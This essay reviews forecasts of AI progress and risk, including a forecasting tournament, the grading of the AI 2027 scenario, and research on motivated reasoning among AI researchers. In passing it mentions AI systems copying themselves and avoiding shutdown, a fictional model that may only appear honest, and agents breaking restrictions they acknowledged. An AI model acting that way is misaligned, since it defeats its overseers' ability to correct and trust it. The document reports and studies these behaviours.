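The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

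By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The last column below shows the probability experts gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability superforecasters gave it.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
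|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the ratios gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, but that would be right only if the four results were independent. The same advances in language models produced all of them, so the true factor is much smaller.

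The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected faster change in every field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

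Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between people's scores and their estimates of existential risk. This isn't evidence that the low and high estimates are equally good, because many of the 38 questions had little to do with AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may be unrelated to judgement about superintelligence. More results will arrive in 2030, including whether Bostrom has said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

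### Looking for a crux

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 people who worked together for eight weeks in 2023. Eleven were sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts. The other eleven were concerned experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused the changes in their forecasts.

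The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change their probability estimates, preferably by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the participants' estimates, or roughly one percentage point.

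An invented example shows why even a relevant question may narrow a disagreement so little. A concerned person gives the dangerous finding a probability of 50%. Her credence in catastrophe is now 20%, and it would become 22% if the finding happened and 18% if it didn't. A sceptic gives the finding 10%. His credence in catastrophe is now about 0.12%, and it would become 1% if the finding happened and 0.02% if it didn't. The gap between them is therefore about 19.9 points. If the finding happened, his credence would rise to about eight times its current level, but the gap would widen to 21 points because hers would rise by more points. If it didn't happen, the gap would shrink to about 18. She expects an average gap of 19.5 points and he expects 18.3, so the average of their expectations is that the gap will narrow by about one point.

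Sceptics and concerned participants mostly agreed about how capable AI would become. They gave probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The groups gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years.

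They also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities or power-seeking would change their views. The Hugging Face incident is closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, so it would be useful to ask the same 22 people again. Both groups thought it would be highly informative if their peers changed their minds. That might reflect respect for their peers' judgement or pressure to agree with them. Bias is therefore another possible reason that eight weeks of discussion changed so little.

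### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contains far more dates than most arguments about superintelligence. One of its writers, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but it would have given readers less to check. The scenario's overall pace matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

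In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the AI 2027 scenario, the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence happens during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months after the scenario's publication, and 21/0.65 is about 32 months, which moves the start of the step to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the project estimated that the step would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

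The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

The 65% also depends on choices the graders made. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen concern computing, so the graders averaged the categories instead. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was on schedule compared with the forecasters' model, but a third too slow compared with their published graph, which contained an error. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that a low grade for AI's contribution to research came mostly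 from a new estimate of the starting point, not from slower progress since then.

The result is still informative, because someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 did worse than these writers, and someone who expected superintelligence by Christmas did worse still. *2025 in AI predictions* records several predictions that overestimated progress, including one person's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

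### Why accuracy about capabilities doesn't settle the danger

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. It gives the example of Lifland and Mechanize, the company that Barnett and colleagues founded. Lifland's side considers catastrophe a serious possibility, and Mechanize's founders reject the claim that doom is nearly certain, so the two sides may agree about much of the progress leading up to the outcome and still expect different outcomes.

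The predictions in *AI 2027* that concern danger most directly were the hardest to grade. Its fictional company trains a model to follow written principles, hoping to make it helpful, harmless and honest. AI Futures Project noted that real companies were already doing this when the scenario appeared, which made it an easy prediction. It is harder to grade whether such training works. Even the fictional company can't tell whether its model is honest or has only learned to seem so. The scenario also said that models in ordinary use would stop producing incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users encouraged them. The graders weren't sure whether xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" counted against this, because users had partly provoked it. A reader commented under the LessWrong copy of the grading that "aligned" remains a claim and not a measurement until something goes badly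 wrong.

Sceptics' predictions can be just as hard to score. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicted that nothing "particularly scary" would happen by the end of 2027. Some people would say the attack on Hugging Face has already proved this wrong, and others would say the attack doesn't count because nobody died.

Forecasters could instead predict how often the next generation of agents will break a restriction they have acknowledged, or whether a remedy that works in one kind of task will work in another. Optimists and pessimists should give different answers to these questions even if they agree about every benchmark. The forecasters would have to agree beforehand on how to hide the test from the agents and who would judge the results.

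## What motivated reasoning is and how it is measured

In 2023, people worried about the dangers of AI and people sceptical of them spent eight weeks discussing the subject and hardly changed their minds. Each side could accuse the other of believing what it wanted to believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. They have studied it for decades, but it is hard to prove even in a laboratory.

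### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the conclusion a person wants to reach, not only by the wish to be accurate. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for both, but most later writers mean only the directional kind.

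In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters when they search for material to support it. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones and think of reasons why her personality suits academic work. Every memory may be accurate, but she doesn't notice that she could have used other memories to argue the opposite. If the evidence against what she wants to believe is strong enough, she will have to accept a conclusion she dislikes.

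Accuracy goals often improve reasoning. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Philip Tetlock found that this happened only if people knew they would have to justify their judgements before they saw the evidence, so the expectation seems to have changed how they took the evidence in. But effort doesn't help people who have the wrong idea of how to reason. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to useless information.

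### What motivated reasoning is not

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and notice evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. A man who fears he has heart disease may notice every flutter in his chest and forget the hours without one, even though he hopes he is wrong.

In motivated reasoning, a person builds a case for a conclusion they want to reach. Wishful thinking also starts from a wish but needs no reasoning, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and just feels that it will win. The conclusion of motivated reasoning also needn't be pleasant. For example, an engineer who has warned for years that a dam will burst may want to find cracks in it, because a sound dam would make her look foolish.

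A selection effect is a pattern of opinion caused by who joins or stays in a group. Members of a parachuting club probably think parachuting is safer than their neighbours do, because people who think it is too dangerous don't join. A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's situation, not about how they think. A surveyor who earns a fee only if a house sale goes through has a conflict of interest even if her report is honest.

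People may also disagree without bias because they started with different credences. For example, two doctors who see the same rash may reach different diagnoses if measles is common where one works and rare where the other does.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, ran the best-known experiment with three colleagues. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented results. Some participants read that it came from a trial of a new skin cream:

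| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't use it (107 of 128), so the users did worse. The large number in the first box makes the cream look effective.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime results from cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns, with columns for crime going down and crime going up. The researchers swapped the column headings for some people in each group, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban helped and sometimes that it did harm. They chose the numbers so that the usual shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and 59% of participants got it wrong, more than would be expected from random guessing.

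Participants also took a test of numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Among the top tenth of scorers, 75% read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57% did so for the gun table. Liberals did better on the gun table when it showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when it showed the opposite. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the skin cream.

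Kahan and colleagues found, surprisingly, that more numerate people were more divided along political lines. Among people who got three questions right on the numeracy test, those whose politics favoured the correct answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly than those whose politics favoured the wrong one. Among people who got seven right, the gap was 45 points. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the size of the effect was very uncertain from the start.

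Kahan and colleagues suggested that people accept the quick, wrong answer if it suits their politics. If it doesn't, they look again, but only those who are good with numbers are likely to find the mistake. The researchers argued that people have a reason to think this way, because one person's opinion about gun laws has no effect on crime but may make her friends stop trusting her. If the researchers are right, skill at mathematics could make people in the debate about superintelligence better at defending their own side without making them more accurate.

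### What the replications found

Other researchers have mostly failed to find this extra bias among numerate people. An early replication attempt, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), found motivated reasoning, but not more of it among numerate people. A guest post on Kahan's research blog, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether this was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that replications might fail because their samples were small and unrepresentative.

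In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to answer that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers had agreed that the panel was suitable. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by about the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference may be due to chance.

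*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports a study of 1,000 American adults. Numerate people showed extra bias when participants were grouped by their existing beliefs about gun control, but not when they were grouped by political identity. Yu and Opfer registered their plan only after analysing data from 429 participants, so the evidence is weaker than if they had registered it in advance. They also showed people the same data as coloured lines of equal length, which raised accuracy by 75% regardless of topic or politics. Many mistakes may therefore come from difficulty with fractions.

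Even the basic bias doesn't always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 participants did about equally well on tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. However, Stagnaro and colleagues acknowledge that one independent team found the numeracy effect in Australia and that several others had mixed results. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* calls the science "hardly settled".

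That is a fair description of when the bias occurs. The narrower claim that numerate people are *more* biased now has more evidence against it than for it. People seem to misread unwelcome data more often on some topics, but numerate people usually misread it less than others do.

### Bias or a strong prior

Someone who rejects surprising evidence may be biased, or may be weighing it correctly against a strong prior. This is an identification problem, because the same data fit both explanations. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s raised it against all the research on motivated reasoning. A student who blames a failed exam on bad luck may be protecting her pride, but if she has passed every other exam, bad luck is also a plausible explanation.

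Suppose an institute reports that a new AI system is dangerous. Before reading the report, Anna and Ben each had a 50% credence that it was dangerous. Anna thinks the institute would report danger 90% of the time if the system was dangerous and 10% of the time if it was safe. Her likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so her credence rises to 90%. Ben agrees with the 90% figure but thinks the institute would also report danger for 80% of safe systems. His likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so his credence rises to about 53%.

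Ben applied Bayes' rule correctly. If he is biased, the bias is in his figure of 80%, and we would need to know how he arrived at it. He may have counted the institute's false alarms, or he may own shares in the company that built the system.

Two people who trust a source equally can come to disagree about it after reading the same report. Clara and David both have a credence of 80% that the institute is careful, in which case its reports are right 95% of the time. If it isn't careful, they are right half the time. Clara's credence in the danger is 5%, and David's is 95%. They then read the institute's report, which concludes that the danger is real. Clara's credence in the danger rises to about 24%, but her credence that the institute is careful falls to 43%. David's credence that it is careful rises to 88%. Bayes' rule leads each of them to judge the institute by whether it agreed with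 them, even though this looks like bias.

Kahan's table avoids part of this problem, because people can say what the numbers show without believing the study. But prior beliefs may still affect how carefully people read. A shopkeeper whose till shows ten times her usual takings will count the money again, even though she hopes the figure is right. Similarly, someone who sincerely expects gun bans to reduce crime may check a table carefully only when it seems to show that they don't.

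Stagnaro and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling for participants' prior beliefs. People were still about 8 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics, and another 6 points when it matched what they already believed. Prior beliefs therefore don't seem to explain the whole bias, unless the researchers measured them too crudely.

### Designs that try to separate the two

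Experimenters can randomly assign what people will want to believe. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues reported an experiment in which students read the same file about a motorcycle accident and then negotiated as either the injured rider or the driver he was suing. Those playing the rider expected the judge to award more money than those playing the driver did. Because the roles were random, the two groups should have had similar prior beliefs. The gap was much smaller when students learned their roles only after reading the file, which suggests, like Tetlock's result, that goals mainly affect how people take in evidence.

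Researchers can also pay people for correct answers. Some people may say that a gun ban failed just to support their party, and a small reward may persuade them to say what they really think. A reward announced before people see the table may also make them work harder, while one announced after they have finished reading can change only what they report. In some experiments, payments have reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. But researchers can't use payment to separate a motive from a strong prior, because someone who sincerely believes their answer has no reason to change it for money.

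The economist Michael Thaler designed a test in which prior beliefs shouldn't matter. He asks people for their median belief about a quantity, the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose a woman's median for the number of burglaries in a city last year is 4,000. She then receives a message that the true number is higher. It comes either from a source that always tells the truth or from one that always says the opposite, and she has to judge which.

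She reported that the true number is as likely to be above 4,000 as below it, so the truthful source and the lying source were equally likely to send this message. Its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which gives her no evidence about which one sent it. If she trusts the message more because it suits her party, a strong prior can't be the reason. Thaler found that people did trust messages more when the messages suited their politics. The test works only if people report their medians carefully. If her median was really 5,000, a message that the truth is above 4,000 would be evidence that the source is truthful.

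Paying people for correct answers and Thaler's test both require questions whose answers the experimenter knows. Researchers therefore can't use either method to study beliefs about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but both could work for narrower questions, such as how often a particular AI model broke a rule in a test.

### Judging AI from a table

In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) used tables like Kahan's to study attitudes to AI in Germany. Their first study, with 1,692 adults, was about processing applications for parking permits. The second, with 2,464, covered the safety of self-driving cars and forecasts of whether prisoners would reoffend. They preregistered both studies.

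In one version of the parking table, 348 applicants were satisfied with human clerks and 98 were dissatisfied, while 202 were satisfied with an AI system and 41 were dissatisfied. The AI did better in this version, with 83% satisfied compared with 78% for the clerks, but the clerks did better in others. A comparison group saw the same numbers with neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Before seeing any table, participants answered questions about their general attitude to AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly.

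In the parking case, attitudes to AI made no difference to accuracy when the labels were neutral. With the AI label, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to give it than the comparison group, while people whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for self-driving cars were similar. For forecasts about prisoners, unwelcome results reduced accuracy, but welcome ones didn't increase it. The bias affected both people who liked AI and people who disliked it.

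Views on regulation mattered much less, and had a clear effect only in the case of the prisoners, where they reduced accuracy by up to 15 points. This may be partly because Hemesath and Tepe measured those views with a single question, after finding that answers to several questions about regulation weren't very consistent with one another. When they tried a different question, the effects were stronger.

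The neutral labels are good evidence that something about AI, and not the arithmetic, caused the difference, but it is less clear that the cause was a wish. The attitude scale covers both feelings, such as finding AI sinister, and beliefs, such as whether AI makes mistakes. Someone who expects AI to make mistakes has a reason to check a table more carefully when AI seems to do well in it. Hemesath and Tepe recognise a related difficulty, that people may treat the data as evidence from a source they don't fully trust. Their participants were members of the public judging everyday uses of AI, so the bias could be quite different in size among researchers judging arguments about extinction.

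### The genetic fallacy

Even if researchers showed that someone's belief came from a wish, the belief could still be true. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. However, a motive does reduce the weight of a person's testimony.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of rain. An umbrella seller predicts rain on 90% of wet days and 60% of dry days. His prediction of rain has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises the chance of rain only to about 27%. A forecaster with nothing to sell, who predicts rain on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry days, would raise it to about 69%. The seller's motive makes his prediction weak evidence of rain, but not evidence against it. His prediction of dry weather is stronger evidence, because he is four times as likely to make it on a dry day as on a wet one.

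A person's motive for predicting rain matters less if he points to a dark cloud, since anyone can look at it. But he may not have mentioned the blue sky behind us, so we should look there too.

An employee who says her company's AI systems are safe may have money at stake, and a campaigner who says they will kill everyone may have his reputation at stake. These motives are reasons to give their word less weight and to check what they left out, but they aren't evidence about whether training gives an AI the goals its developers intend. Surveys of AI researchers and analyses of company incentives can help us decide how much to trust testimony, but only if we apply the same standard to people we agree with. Research suggests that expert scientists also sometimes reason towards conclusions they want. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan calls this humbling, unless motivated reasoning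 leads us to see it only in those who disagree with us.

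## Evidence of motivated reasoning in AI communities

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates motivated reasoning about AI risk among AI researchers, rationalists or effective altruists. Hemesath and Tepe's experiments with tables about AI tested the German public. The only evidence about the communities themselves is indirect and comes from surveys, collections of old predictions and analyses of interviews. Motivated reasoning could produce most of the patterns in this evidence, but people with different opinions may also have joined different groups, know different things, or have started with different credences.

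Some members of these communities suspect motivated reasoning within them. *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, which describes itself as "half-baked at best", argues that the movement's incentives and institutions make motivated reasoning worse, as does selection in who makes which arguments. If only the people who favour a project write about its benefits, readers will get a one-sided picture even if every writer is honest. These arguments are a good reason to look for bias, but they don't establish how much there is.

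### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

The oldest test concerns the wish to live long enough to benefit from a technology. MIT researcher Pattie Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers. She compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy, and the two reportedly matched in every case. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, but by then the data no longer existed.

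In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked the law against a database of predictions about AI going back to 1950. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. If the law held, most of the predicted dates for human-level AI should have fallen near the end of the predictor's expected life. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of it.

*The Maes-Garreau Law*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports a later test that used a newer version of the same database. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

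These results are evidence that one particular wish doesn't drive predictions, but they are weaker evidence about wishful thinking in general. AI Impacts points out that uploading might directly save people from death, but human-level AI wouldn't. Someone who wants to see AI may also be content with any date in their lifetime, which for a young person allows almost any guess. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it soon. Even a clear link wouldn't prove wishful thinking, because someone who thinks AI is easy to build may also think it is easy to control.

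Armstrong and Sotala also found it suspicious that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. That is soon enough to make a predictor's work seem important and late enough that nobody will hold them to the prediction during their career. Experts and non-experts seemed equally likely to predict such dates, which suggested that the experts had no special insight.

Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this comparison was a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had used a spreadsheet column that recorded how someone arrived at a prediction, not whether the person was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, 54% of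 predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are very sparse, and an honest person who thinks AGI needs a few more decades of work would choose the same dates as someone who finds them convenient.

### Who enters the field

In the same database, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher in other areas of AI. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty years between the least optimistic.

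AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* offers three explanations. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, AGI researchers may know something that others don't yet know, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as a career. Only the first might involve wishful thinking, and it could also be due to poor planning.

Selection can produce a consensus without any bad reasoning. Imagine 1,000 computing students, of whom 100 think that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Twenty of those 100 take jobs in AI safety, and so do nine of the other 900. Among the 29 new safety researchers, 69% expect a catastrophe, compared with 10% of the students, though nobody has changed their mind. The strong consensus among the researchers contains no information the students didn't already have. In the same way, an AI company could end up with a staff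 who nearly all think its work is safe.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that selection could account for up to all of the two-decade gap, but notes that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. Selection also affects forecasting contests. Epoch AI reports that the 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025 were mostly junior, expected advanced AI fairly soon and gave high estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The organisers had recruited them mainly through posts on X and an AI newsletter.

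Expertise now looks like a better explanation of the gap than when AI Impacts described it, because AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. AGI researchers' forecasts could still have been biased by a wish for AI to come soon, even if they turn out to be right.

### Two surveys and the people behind them

AI Impacts also produced the best-known figures on what AI researchers fear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. Half of those who answered the question gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

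Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to the questions in a survey by AI Impacts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He pointed out that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it might happen. Critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting it.

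The funding doesn't show that the answers are wrong. A more specific problem is that only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. If those who found the questions absurd mostly declined, as Dietterich did, the remaining answers would be too pessimistic, and the median would be misleading even if every respondent had reasoned well.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London report on an open-ended question they asked AI researchers in June and July 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

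The two surveys are compatible. A researcher could give extinction a probability of 5% and still name misinformation as her main worry because it is already happening.

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team divided the categories. They counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into several categories. But if we merge these categories, we should also merge malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which together appeared in nearly 25% of answers. The way people use AI was therefore the more common worry whether or not we merge categories.

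Each team asked a question that suited its outlook. AI Impacts studies the long-term future of AI and asked about extinction. The UCL team wants more public discussion of harms that already concern people, and it asked a question likely to draw answers about them. A reader who suspects one team of choosing its questions to get a result has the same reason to suspect the other, but neither survey contains evidence that either team did this.

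### Whether company researchers worry less

The UCL survey allows a rough test of the financial motive. If people play down the risk of extinction to protect their salaries or shares, researchers in companies should mention it less often than academics. But Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same proportion of each group mentioned it.

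This is only weak evidence against the motive. About 23% of the respondents worked in industry or government, so if they answered the open question as often as everyone else, only about 30 of them named existential risk. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Other answers did differ, with company researchers more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of them named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations. A wish to defend their employers would explain both results, but so would selection, since people who worry about AI's environmental effects may avoid such jobs. But company researchers were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%), which is not what we would expect if they were trying to protect the value of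 their shares.

Different prior beliefs best explain another large difference in the survey. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 1% and 10%. Someone who doubts that anyone will build AGI has little reason to fear it, so we don't need motivated reasoning to explain the difference.

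### Unequal familiarity with the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts about the beliefs behind their estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability a person assigns to a catastrophe caused by AI. The answers formed two clusters. People in one thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that others overstate the danger. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

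People in the "tool" cluster knew less about AI safety research. Among experts less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 41% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject. 63% of experts had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek things like its own survival whatever its final goal, or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

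Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity. People who can explain what "Mercury in retrograde" means are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but mainly because believers have a reason to learn the term. Similarly, researchers who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than those who find the idea silly. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a critic could just as easily blame ignorance for their concern.

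Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read, the closest anyone has come to an experiment on this question. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the data weren't strong enough to show that any text had an effect.

The warnings made less difference than we would expect if scepticism came mostly from not having heard the arguments. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past them. Field thinks some readers may have been defensive. Others may have already known the arguments or found them weak. One participant complained that a text extended a trend on a graph as if it had to continue, which is a reasonable objection whatever their motives.

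The sample is too small to show much about incentives. Every average score for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven took part, and the averages for industry staff fit a group of fourteen. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that paid for the study. Industry staff were the least likely to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. They averaged 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers and 2.29 for academics. Financial motives would be expected to produce the opposite order, but with groups this small the order may be due to chance.

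### Where public figures disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them scientists and company founders. The models split each argument into premises and labelled them as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. They then compared about 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk to find premises that couldn't both be true.

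| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the danger is overstated and expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently and that people would get no second chance after a serious failure.

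This is consistent with people reasoning carefully from different priors, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. Wishes can influence forecasts more easily than beliefs about present facts, because nobody can check a forecast yet. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argue as they do, and they note that people's private reasoning may differ from what they say in public.

*Motivated Political Reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2022) found in an experiment with 1,500 American adults that values can also influence beliefs about facts. Participants did not distort their beliefs when they had a financial incentive to do so. If AI researchers are similar, moral commitment may be a more likely source of bias than money. But the financial incentives in an experiment are far smaller than a founder's stake in a successful start-up.

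### Incentives on every side

Most groups have some reason to want the danger to be small and some reason to want it to be large, though people often assume that each group's incentives favor only one side.

| Group | Reasons to want the danger to be small | Reasons to want it to be large |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Their shares may lose value if governments restrict AI, and nobody likes to think their work is dangerous | A dangerous product sounds powerful, and strict rules may keep out smaller rivals |
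| Safety organisation staff | They want to live, and would like their work to succeed | Donors pay for work on serious problems, and their reputations depend on past warnings |
| Academic researchers | Talk of extinction may draw attention and money away from their own subject | They may get grants and publicity for work on safety |
| Accelerationists | Some have investments at stake, and their friends mock people who worry | If AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, they can say their own country must build it first |
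| People outside the field | It is comfortable to dismiss a frightening claim | It is exciting to live at a turning point in history |

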